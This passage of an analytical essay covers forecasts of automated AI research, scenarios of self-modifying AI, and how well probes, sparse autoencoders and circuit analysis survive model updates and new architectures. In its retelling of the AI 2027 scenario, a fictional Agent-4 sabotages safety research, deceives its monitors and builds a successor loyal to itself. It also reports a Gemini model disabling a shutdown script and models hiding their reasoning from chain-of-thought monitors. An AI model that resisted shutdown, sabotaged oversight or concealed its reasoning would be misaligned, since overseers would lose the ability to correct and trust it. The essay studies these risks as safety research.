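| AI Futures Model, filtered for a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| AI's help per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
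| Staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027, if software progress can sustain itself |

When the simulations also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, they gave later dates than February. Most of the simpler methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late. Several of them also rely on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of rows suggests.

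Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if software can keep improving ever faster without more chips, which sceptics dispute. In an earlier model, from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one outcome is a population of AI researchers who think 120 times as fast as people. Davidson and Houlden call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers.

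The figure of 1.7 is uncertain, as METR's assessment left room for a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, its contribution is a factor of about 1.2 at the low end, which would have surprised hardly anyone, and more than 2 at the high end. Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 is also much harder than making staff 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on chips, and more productive staff don't increase the supply. Even with the largest role for labour that METR's simpler model allows, staff would have to be about four and a half times as productive to raise research output that much. Some Anthropic employees report gains of this size, but outsiders have good reasons to doubt those reports. Either the reports are more accurate than they seem, or 1.7 is too high, or labour matters more than Kwa assumed.

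In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points to the redacted evidence and the timing. METR published its estimate shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market debut, at which the company was aiming for a $1.4 trillion valuation. Anthropic would gain from looking close to an intelligence explosion. But METR took no payment for the work, and we can't infer from Anthropic's motive in which direction the estimate is wrong.

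Mowshowitz thinks people were right to move their dates earlier but worries that some are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%. Unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. This seems a better reading of the evidence than a firm date in 2027, because it accounts for the acceleration without depending on the 1.7 being accurate and allows for a date nearer Kwa's 2032.

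### The case against an intelligence explosion

In September 2026, Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is usually an optimist, made the best-known numerical case against an intelligence explosion. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now just to sustain itself. Naam argues that progress gets harder as ideas run out and that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace, so better AI may be necessary to stop progress from slowing down.

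The midpoints of METR's ranges support Naam on direction, if not on size. At those midpoints, α is about a third of β, so with a fixed supply of chips the loop would have to be about three times as strong. The AI Futures Project replies that counting only labour and chips leaves out research taste. But in its own median case, taste alone does not produce an explosion, so Naam and the project disagree less on this point than their dates suggest.

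Naam also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration. That claim now looks doubtful, because METR reported about six weeks later that Anthropic's pace had doubled. His estimate of the loop's strength could still be right if the doubling came from a one-off improvement in training. Naam says that he could be wrong and that the field needs better data.

His conclusion is only partly reassuring. He expects AI to keep improving much faster than nearly any other technology. An AI that builds its successor in 2028 would be consistent with his argument, as long as the successor didn't then set off a runaway process.

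Lambert (2026) takes a similar position in *Lossy self-improvement*, but without calculations. He accepts that AI already makes research much easier and expects a year or more of rapid progress. But he thinks friction and growing complexity use up part of each gain before it reaches the next round. Most of the formulas above have no term for these losses, although since August the AI Futures Model has included the training time needed before a software improvement takes effect. That change made its fastest explosions less likely.

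Another objection, from Reed (2026) in *The Goodhart Singularity*, is that AI can't get good at solving problems without a source of those problems, and that the only source is slow, expensive work in the real world. An AI improving itself inside a data centre might become very good at AI research but remain mediocre at running a hospital. This is a strong argument against expecting AI to be superintelligent at everything as soon as research is automated, but a much weaker one against expecting AI to design new AI, because the problems of AI research are already inside the data centre.

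The blogger titotal, an early critic of the *AI 2027* forecasts, doubted the method. If the date depends mainly on how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets, and the forecasters have to guess that number, a sophisticated simulation can make that guess look more rigorous than it is. titotal wanted evidence that the newer model fits real data. Kwa thinks a test on older data is probably impossible even for his simpler model, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

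One reply is that models with different structures still give similar broad periods. Kwa believes that any reasonable model predicts superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone slows it down. But titotal's complaint still holds for exact dates. The first real test came in November 2026. If METR's estimate is right, the AI Futures Model had predicted much slower progress than actually occurred. A year earlier, its makers had decided that their previous model predicted progress that was much too fast.

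### How automated research could bring continual learning

All of these models date the automation of AI research, but none dates the arrival of models that keep learning during use. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a blog post, quotes a June 2025 reply to Patel in which Kokotajlo connected the two. Patel had given even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Kokotajlo, who thought this was their only serious disagreement, gave even odds by the end of 2028. He argued that research would speed up once AI could do all the coding, and again when AI took over the rest of the research. An invention that feels like it belongs in 2032 would then arrive later that same year.

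If continual learning is four years away at the usual pace of research, it would take about two years and four months at 1.7 times that pace, and about five months at ten times. The same calculation applies to new architectures, which the AI Futures Project also expects soon after automation speeds up research.

Patel replied in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if one AI researcher can't learn from experience, he doubted a million copies would work out how to do it. But a researcher can study an ability without having it. Kokotajlo has suggested that large collections of files, regular weight updates and lessons pooled from many agents could make up for what the AI researchers lack. Patel has since come to much the same view.

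Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave another reason to think ordinary research could solve the problem. He wrote that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning can do the same for AI. Today's models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but both differences are a matter of degree and are shrinking.

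Some of the work may not speed up much. Testing whether an accounting assistant still handles payroll properly after a year of learning from real clients takes a year, unless simulated clients are good enough. Companies would also still have to pay for separate weights for each customer. Continual learning could therefore reach products well after AI researchers have solved it in the laboratory. New architectures wouldn't face these obstacles, because a developer can put a new design into its next model as soon as it beats the old one.

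## Scenarios of the arrival of self-modifying AI

A scenario is a detailed story about the future. Writing one requires putting events in order, and therefore deciding which safety tools still work at each point. A safety researcher can plan little from a probability alone, such as even odds of automated AI research by the end of 2027, because it leaves open whether the AI doing the research will write its reasoning in English and whether any government will know that it exists.

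The best-known scenario of self-modifying AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Futures Project. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research during 2027. The team wrote the story one period at a time by asking what would happen next, then discarded that draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got feedback from more than 100 people.

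### Daily weight updates

In January 2027 of the story, OpenBrain trains its model Agent-2 almost continuously. Every day it replaces the model's weights with a new version trained on data the previous day's version produced. This process is more orderly than having an accounting assistant learn from its own clients, because OpenBrain chooses the training material.

Safety tests still work at this stage, although each result describes weights that OpenBrain will soon replace. The safety team finds that an escaped Agent-2 might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, but the tests can't show whether it would try. Agent-2 still reasons in text, so researchers can get a good idea of what it is doing by reading its chain of thought.

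The government can still act too. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for internal use, but a few dozen US officials know what it can do. The President's staff give him options up to nationalising the company, and he chooses to add security requirements to a military contract. Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights soon afterwards.

### Reasoning that people can't read

In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain find a way for AI to reason without words. A model that reasons in text has to squeeze its thoughts into tokens. If it chooses from 100,000 possible tokens, each one carries

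log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits,

or about as much as a single number inside the network. The new model, Agent-3, instead passes lists of several thousand numbers from its later layers back to its earlier ones, which could carry more than 1,000 times as much information. The scenario calls this "neuralese". Agent-3's long-term memory also consists of such lists, so nobody can open it and read it like a notes file.

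Researchers now have to ask Agent-3 to translate its thoughts, or study them with interpretability tools. By April they have worked out some of the circuits that Agent-3 uses to retrieve knowledge, and have trained probes that monitor the network's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour, such as plotting against people. They can also wipe a copy's memory, ask it the same question in a different way and compare the answers. This check works because the memory is a separate module, and would be much harder if each copy stored what it learned in its own weights.

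None of these tools settles whether Agent-3 is honest. It tells fewer detectable lies as its training goes on, but it might just be getting better at lying.

Some governments can't check Agent-3 when it is new. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release outside the company, so the institute is still uninformed about Agent-3 in May. In August, Britain and other close allies get only limited access to some copies. US officials know more, and by August they have an emergency plan for shutting down data centres.

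### A misaligned system that helps build its successor

Agent-4 arrives in September. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, and they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Its huge training programme mixes new skills with safety training and mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. Agent-4 ends up misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those OpenBrain intended.

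Tracing circuits no longer helps, because Agent-4 is too complicated even for Agent-3 to analyse. The probes still work to some extent and show Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to, but they also give false alarms. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, which suggests that Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage that research.

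This evidence alarms the safety team but doesn't prove anything. After a whistleblower leaks it, the government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee with the power to take Agent-4 out of use. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

In November, Agent-4 works out how its own network functions and rewrites much of it as long but readable code. Interpretability has succeeded, but Agent-4 has used it to build Agent-5, a more capable successor that is loyal to Agent-4. People still have their monitoring system, but Agent-5 largely designed it. Officials keep their formal powers but increasingly rely on Agent-5 for advice about how to use them. December is probably the last month in which people could have kept control.

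Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a second ending, in which OpenBrain stops using Agent-4. The company goes back to the pre-training behind Agent-2, removes the neuralese and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but researchers can read its plans, and they use what they learn to find a training method that aligns its successor.

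In this story, unreadable reasoning therefore damages oversight more than daily weight updates do, because OpenBrain can keep training Safer-1 and still supervise it. This assumes that Safer-1's written reasoning matches what it computes, which might not be true of a real model. *AI 2027* allows for a happier version in which the first AI systems to automate research still reason in mostly faithful English.

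### Behind schedule and five months ahead

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the story's predictions for 2025 and found that progress overall was at 65% (later 75%) of the predicted pace, but individual results varied widely. The story predicted that the best score on a set of real software problems would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. At 65% of the pace, this would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

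A critic at Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, and that one of the most important measures, AI's boost to research, was much further behind. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that this boost was only 17% of what they had predicted. Their main explanation was that they had overestimated it at the start of 2025.

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues announced that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. This is consistent with the 75% grade, which measures how far a range of quantities have moved rather than how much AI is speeding up progress.

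The new claim also rests on much narrower evidence, the 1.7-fold speed-up that the forecasters derived from METR's study of Anthropic. That figure covers one company and depends on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration.

Even if 1.7 is right, the size of the lead depends on how we compare it with the story. *AI 2027* gives its speed-ups for algorithms alone, which it treats as about half of progress. If the other half continues at its normal speed, algorithms must improve 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast:

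(2.4 + 1) / 2 = 1.7.

OpenBrain passes 2.4 around January 2027, when Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. By this rough conversion, the lead is about two months instead of five.

Neither figure covers daily weight updates or neuralese, the parts of the story that matter most for interpretability. In the story, both happen in 2027, so nobody can grade those predictions yet.

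### A deliberate delay

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation to governments. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this "Plan A" and considers it plausible enough to aim for. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as a wish list.

The delay would give interpretability researchers about ten more years. They could study one generation of AI before the next replaced it, and governments could reject designs that nobody knew how to inspect. The plan's weak point is getting started in time. When the group published it in summer 2026, the plan required governments to prevent an arrival in 2030. By November, the group expected AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, which leaves much less time to negotiate.

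### A brain-like architecture

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the most dangerous AI to come from a different kind of algorithm. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he describes AI that learns the way he thinks the human brain does. One large part starts with no knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. A smaller part supplies rewards, as pain and hunger do in people. The system plans by using its model to predict which actions will be rewarding.

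In this scenario, learning and use are a single process. If a bookkeeper told a brain-like assistant that a third of the baker's electricity was for private use, the assistant would learn this immediately, without a notes file or a separate training run. Because it would keep changing as people used it, regulators would have no finished version to test.

Byrnes supports interpretability research but gives four reasons not to depend on it here:

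1. Some knowledge may be impossible to describe, such as the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charming.
2. Even if researchers can understand one item in the system's model of the world, there may be millions.
3. The system keeps changing, so they would have to keep pausing it to look again.
4. A careless competitor that never pauses would get ahead.

The fourth is about competition, so regulation could help with it. The first two would remain even if every company agreed to pause.

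He also doubts that today's methods for making language models behave would work on a brain-like system. In his view, language models follow instructions sensibly because they learned mostly by imitating people, whereas a brain-like system would learn mostly from rewards. Programmers would still write the reward function, the code that determines what the system finds rewarding, but nobody yet knows what to put in it.

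Byrnes expects superintelligence of this kind in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could come earlier or later than that. He argues that today's models are still far from being able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. Even if that is true, his scenario isn't necessarily distant, because a language model that can't run a company might still be good enough at AI research to find the algorithm he has in mind.

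### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect a much slower transformation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. A new method first has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them.

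In this future, people keep control by fairly ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. Accidents happen while AI still has a limited role, and institutions have time to learn from them. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on making society resilient.

The argument that society will adopt AI slowly is much more convincing for hospitals and banks than for AI companies. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. AI could therefore be designing its successors while most accounting firms are still deciding whether to use the previous year's models.

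The table compares the four scenarios. Only *AI 2027* dates each step, so the other warning times are inferences.

| Scenario | Self-modification | Date | Warning time | What survives of today's safety methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, first ending | Daily weight updates, then AI that designs its successor | 2027 | 11 months from daily updates to the last chance of control | Probes, until Agent-5; shutdown powers, on paper |
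| *AI 2040* | AI-led research that governments hold back | Superintelligence in 2040 | About ten extra years | Potentially most, with time to adapt them |
| Brain-like AGI | Constant learning during use | 5 to 25 years away | Unclear, since a new algorithm may give little notice | Control over the reward function; interpretability as one part of a plan |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Gradual product updates | Decades for the main effects | Years or decades | Most audits, monitoring and access limits |

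### Why detailed stories are persuasive

The standard objection to scenarios is that every added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true. People often miss this. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was, and asked others how likely both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break were. The second group gave a higher probability.

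Stories can also make events look too fast, even if every step takes its most likely length of time. Suppose a story has five steps, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking a year. A writer who always picks the likelier option will write a story that lasts 15 months. But the chance that all five steps go that quickly is 8%, and the median total time is 33 months.

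*AI 2027* describes its story as one of many possible futures. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been its authors' most likely year, while their median dates were somewhat later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggests treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he thought there was about an 80% chance of slower progress.

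The main reply from Kokotajlo and colleagues is that a concrete story is useful even if it turns out to be wrong. They compare their work to military exercises about a war over Taiwan, which help officers notice problems they hadn't considered. Other people can also check precise predictions later, as the grading shows.

This is a good reason to write scenarios, but not to plan around a single one. A reader can remove one detail at a time and see whether the conclusion changes. Without the Chinese theft of Agent-2, OpenBrain would be under less pressure to hurry, but its researchers still couldn't read Agent-3's thoughts. Without neuralese, they might have caught Agent-4 much earlier.

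Policymakers can also test a rule against several futures, as CFG's *The future of AI* recommends. Its five scenarios range from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion. A rule that requires tests before public release would work reasonably well in Narayanan and Kapoor's future, but it would not cover Agent-4, which OpenBrain never releases. A duty to tell the government about powerful internal models would cover Agent-4 and impose little burden if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

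## Interpretability when the model changes

In *AI 2027*, researchers lose one interpretability tool after another as OpenBrain's models change. Tests on real models have had more mixed results. Simple detectors often still work after further training, and researchers can usually repair the ones that don't. Researchers have to rebuild their tools for a new architecture, although the methods for building them have so far carried over fairly well. Reading a model's written reasoning, which is often the easiest method, is already becoming less reliable even without a change of architecture.

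### Four methods and how long their results last

Most interpretability research studies activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. Unlike the weights, they differ from one input to the next.

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know when the accounting assistant is dealing with a private expense. She gives it bills she has already sorted into private and business, and records two activations for each, though real probes read thousands. Private bills produce about (3, 1) and business bills about (1, 1). Training gives the first number a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, so private bills score about 3 and business bills about 1. She sets an alarm to go off at a score of 2.

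A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts that nobody has specified in advance. It approximates the activations x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + …

Each d is the direction for one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Training rewards a sum close to the original activations and penalises active features. The baker's bill might produce the activations (2, 3), which the autoencoder splits into 2 × (1, 0), where (1, 0) is the direction for "electricity", and 3 × (0, 1), where (0, 1) is the direction for "home address". Someone still has to work out what each feature means from the texts that activate it. OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4o, described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), has 2.1 million features and uses 64 of them for each token.

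Circuit analysis traces how parts of a network work together to produce an answer. Given the start of a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, predicts that the next word is "Mary". Researchers found parts that detect which name appears twice, parts that suppress that name and parts that copy the other one. They tested each part by swapping in its activations from a different sentence and checking whether the answer changed. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a sceptical essay, points out that this long analysis explains one word in one small model, and doesn't explain why the model considered those two names in the first place.

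The fourth method, model diffing, compares two versions of a model. One tool for this, a crosscoder, learns a single dictionary of features for both versions but gives each feature a separate direction in each. If the direction for a "home office" feature is long in the updated assistant and has almost zero length in the old one, the month's corrections may have taught the assistant a new concept. But the old assistant may already have had that concept. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains that the penalty on active features can shrink a direction to zero even when the old model uses it, and proposes a check for this mistake.

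All of these methods can be used on a model that keeps changing, because researchers can copy the weights at any moment and study the copy for as long as they like. The important difference between the methods is how long their results stay true of the version people are using. A circuit map is the most likely to go out of date because it depends on the details of particular weights. Probes and autoencoders can still work after an update if the activations keep roughly the same meaning. Model diffing is designed to study what an update changed, and it needs saved versions from before and after.

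### Further training of the same network

The broadest test of old probes on updated models is Duan (2026), *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* Duan trained probes on two open models, with about 2 billion and 7 billion weights, and kept the probes fixed while the models changed. Duan scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

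Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the score by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of tests. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, did so in 43% to 54% of tests. It also pushed about one probe in seven below 0.70, where Duan counted a probe as unusable.

The results depended heavily on what the probe was looking for:

| What the probe detects | Tests with a large drop | Tests with an unusable probe |
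|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Unsafe requests, among safe ones that only sound unsafe | 7.9% | 0% |

A third of the tests in these figures used quantization, which almost never caused a large drop. Privacy probes must therefore have had a large drop in more than 80% of their tests after fine-tuning alone.

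This helps to explain a much more encouraging result. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to chat and reasoning models that developers had made from those four. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, yet the probes' scores changed by less than 0.03 on the main test. But Tsatsos trained the probes on the same set of prompts that Duan used for the sturdiest probe in the table, and a privacy probe might have done much worse.

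A turn of this size does little damage because a probe that keeps using the old direction still measures most of the gap between the two groups. The share it measures equals the cosine of the angle, which is 82% at 35°. The probes on the reasoning models actually kept 88% to 98%. But a probe that keeps working after an update can still make many mistakes. On another set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

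A probe can also fail in practice while its ranking score barely changes. Suppose further training adds 1.5 to the first activation for every bill. Private bills now score 4.5 and business bills 2.5, so the ranking is still perfect, but the alarm at 2 goes off every time. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked for this failure in 16 public model updates. They set each probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In the worst case, that rate rose to 15.12%, while no ranking score in the main tests moved by more than 0.006. In one case, the probe instead became too permissive.

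A developer who checks only the ranking would almost always miss this. In Shire and Kim's first set of updates, that check caught about 2% of the damaged cases, while estimating the alarm rate from stored harmless prompts caught 92%. The second method also wrongly flagged about 10% of the undamaged cases as damaged.

There are several ways to repair a probe:

1. Reset the threshold on stored harmless prompts. In Shire and Kim's first set of updates, this brought the rate of false alarms back to its target, with no new labels.
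2. Realign the activations. Researchers run the same prompts through both versions and fit a formula that turns new activations into old ones, so that the old probe can read them. This repaired all 111 of Duan's probes that needed it. But Shire and Kim found that one common formula left the false-alarm rate well off target in every case, so the threshold needs a reset too.
3. Train a new probe. In Duan's tests, this typically recovered 98% of the lost score.

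New probes can often reuse old labels. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) refits probes throughout fine-tuning, using the labelled prompts and answers from the first fit. Reusing labels works well for questions about the text, such as whether a bill is private, but less well for questions about the model, such as whether it is lying, because the updated model may lie in different cases.

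Checking one shared model therefore takes little compute. The accounting assistant's developer could run the check on 1,000 stored bills after each nightly update. If a million customers each had their own weights, the developer would have to run it on a billion bills a night.

#### Autoencoders as a fixed yardstick

Autoencoders take far more compute to train than probes, so it matters more whether they still work after the model changes, and they often do. Tsatsos describes a test by Kissane and colleagues, who replaced a layer's activations in a chat model with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. Mistral-7B kept 98.85% of that ability with an autoencoder trained on the base model and 99.01% with one trained on the chat model itself. For an early Gemma model, however, the autoencoder trained on the base model reconstructed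 the chat model's activations poorly.

An autoencoder with a good average score can still be weak in the part that matters for safety. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an autoencoder adapted to chat reproduced the direction that governs refusals in a later Gemma model with a similarity of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match, but the base autoencoder reached only 0.86. One possible reason for such gaps, according to *Gemma Scope* (2024), is that fine-tuning mostly changes the importance of old features and adds a few new ones that have little effect on predicting the next word. If so, a test based on predicting text would barely register the new features.

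Because most features survive, researchers can also use an old autoencoder to measure what training has changed. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that fine-tuning shifted only 7% to 27% of features. Most of the strongest shifts were unrelated to safety, but features for manipulation and for requests to bypass restrictions became more active in every model, and features for refusal became less active. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies the same idea to successive checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. It uses the same autoencoder for every checkpoint and subtracts each feature's average activity at the start from its average at the end.

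This kind of tracking can warn that a model has become dangerous. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) follows a model's movement along seven directions related to alignment and predicts which checkpoints have become dangerous. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints, compared with 43.9% when it used seven random directions, so the choice of directions matters. Harmless training also moved the models a long way in some runs, so distance alone would be a poor warning sign.

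Some researchers want to use these tools to control learning as well as watch it. *From Weights to Features* (2026) proposes limiting how far a model's features can move while it learns new tasks. One version of the method stores only a list of the features each task uses, so it needs no old training data.

A fixed dictionary has no entry for a concept the model learns later. Suppose the accounting assistant used to sort every bill as private or business, and now has a concept of a home office. A probe for "private" may still work perfectly on the old examples while the assistant decides the baker's case using the new concept. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the same problem in safety training, where a model may stop refusing a request because it has learned to classify the request differently. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which combines a toy model with a small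 demonstration, proposes training the autoencoder alongside the model so that the dictionary can add entries for new concepts.

All of these tests cover a single update or a limited training run, but continual learning could mean hundreds of updates a year. Their effect depends on whether the small changes add up. Suppose each nightly update turns a probe's direction by 1°. If every turn is in the same direction, the total reaches 90° after three months and the probe is useless. If the turns are in random directions across thousands of dimensions, the total after a year is only about 19°, which Tsatsos's probes could easily tolerate. The random case may be too optimistic, because an assistant that learns the same trade every day might drift steadily in one direction.

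### A new architecture

The best-tested alternative to the transformer is Mamba, a recurrent network. A transformer can look back at all the earlier text in its window, whereas Mamba keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text and updates it at every token.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared a small Mamba model with a transformer of similar size. They trained separate autoencoders on the two models and ran the same million tokens through both. For each transformer feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly. The average correlation was 0.74. Two transformers that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data reached 0.76, and two autoencoders trained on the same transformer reached 0.81. The change of architecture therefore lowered the average correlation by about 0.02, much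 less than the 0.19 by which two autoencoders trained on the same transformer fell short of a perfect match.

The matches were best for simple features, such as punctuation marks and parts of words. More complex features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Safety researchers care about complex concepts such as deception, so the average probably overstates how well matching would work for them.

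Wang and colleagues also found similar circuits in the transformer and Mamba, including one that continues repeated patterns. If "Baker" was followed by "Ltd" earlier in the text, the circuit predicts "Ltd" after the next "Baker". But Mamba often stores information about a word one position later than the word itself. Someone who used the transformer's circuit as a guide to Mamba would find the right mechanism but often look for the information one position too early.

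Other comparisons disagree about how much carries over. Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, found that only 0.02% of a Mamba model's features diverged from those of a transformer. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that only 5% of features can transfer between architectures, because features that look alike often encode different information. Both results can be right, since two features can respond to the same words while the rest of each network uses them differently. The stricter transfer test is the better guide for a safety tool, which has to detect what the model will do with a concept.

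A close match between features isn't enough for an old tool to work on a new model. Tsatsos cites work on models with deliberately hidden triggers, where a direction that exposed the trigger in one model also worked in others built on the same base model, but not in those built on a different one. After a change of architecture, researchers should therefore expect to retrain every probe and autoencoder and retrace every circuit. They can keep their labelled prompts, their code for training autoencoders and their ideas about what to look for.

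Autoencoders have already proved useful beyond transformers that write from left to right. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trained them on a diffusion language model, which starts with masked words and fills them in. After the model was fine-tuned, the autoencoders still worked about as well as they do in fine-tuned left-to-right models, except at the deepest layer.

Mamba is an incomplete test of how self-modification would affect interpretability, because its weights stay fixed during use and only its running summary changes. Titans and Hope change some of their weights as they read. Two copies that start with identical weights could differ within hours, and a circuit that runs through the changing memory might exist in only one of them. A researcher would have to save the memory along with each result, then check whether the result still held after the model had read something else. A probe on a part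 that stays fixed would be easier to reuse, but its readings could still shift as the memory feeding that part changed.

Developers' design choices can make a changing model easier or harder to interpret. *angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests asking whether people can follow how the system finds a memory, whether they can detach the memory from the model, and whether the model has to reason about a memory in words before using it. A completely different architecture could still do well on all three.

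### Reasoning that people can't read

Researchers can answer many questions about a model's behaviour without looking at its activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, gives an example. A Gemini model was solving maths problems and had been told it would soon be shut down. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The team read its chain of thought and found confusion about which instruction took priority. After the team specified in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

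Reading a model's written reasoning takes few resources and doesn't depend on particular weights. A new model with a new architecture needs no new probe or dictionary as long as it reasons in English. But a model may leave its real reasons out of the text, or may not need the text to work out the answer.

Both weaknesses became more serious in 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In December, the UK AI Security Institute described a similar trend across leading models and added that models can increasingly control what their reasoning shows when asked. *Loss of Oversight*, a May paper by the institute's Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues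 (2026), examined how AI systems might become harder to audit and monitor.

OpenAI researchers found in November that a model's ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pre-training. If this continues, how long people can rely on written reasoning may depend more on how fast pre-training improves than on when someone invents neuralese. OpenAI's pre-training loss has been falling much faster since February, so reading a model's chain of thought could stop being useful sooner than its record up to 2025 suggested.

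People could not read a model's reasoning in neuralese, but researchers could still train probes and autoencoders on it, because its lists of numbers would be activations. Labels would be harder to get, since training a probe to detect plotting against people requires examples of a model plotting, and written reasoning is one of the best places to find them. A sensible precaution would be to collect such examples now and test the probes on cases where the model doesn't put its plotting into words.

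Unwritten reasoning might be easier to study in one respect. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that standard techniques often fail on today's reasoning models because these models pick each written token partly at random, which interrupts the calculation of how an early step influenced a later one. Reasoning that passes straight back into the network as numbers needn't cause this interruption. But this would help only researchers who have access to the model and can use resource-intensive methods. Everyone else would lose the simple method of reading the model's reasoning, which the UK institute judges other methods can't yet fully replace.

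Developers have commercial reasons to keep a model's reasoning and memory in words. *angles of attack* argues that developers who debug their products by reading text will build more and more software around that text, so an unreadable alternative would have to be much better before they switched. This makes a sudden move to neuralese less likely, but it doesn't prevent a model that still writes in English from doing more of its thinking before it writes.

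### Can full understanding arrive in time?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and thought AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

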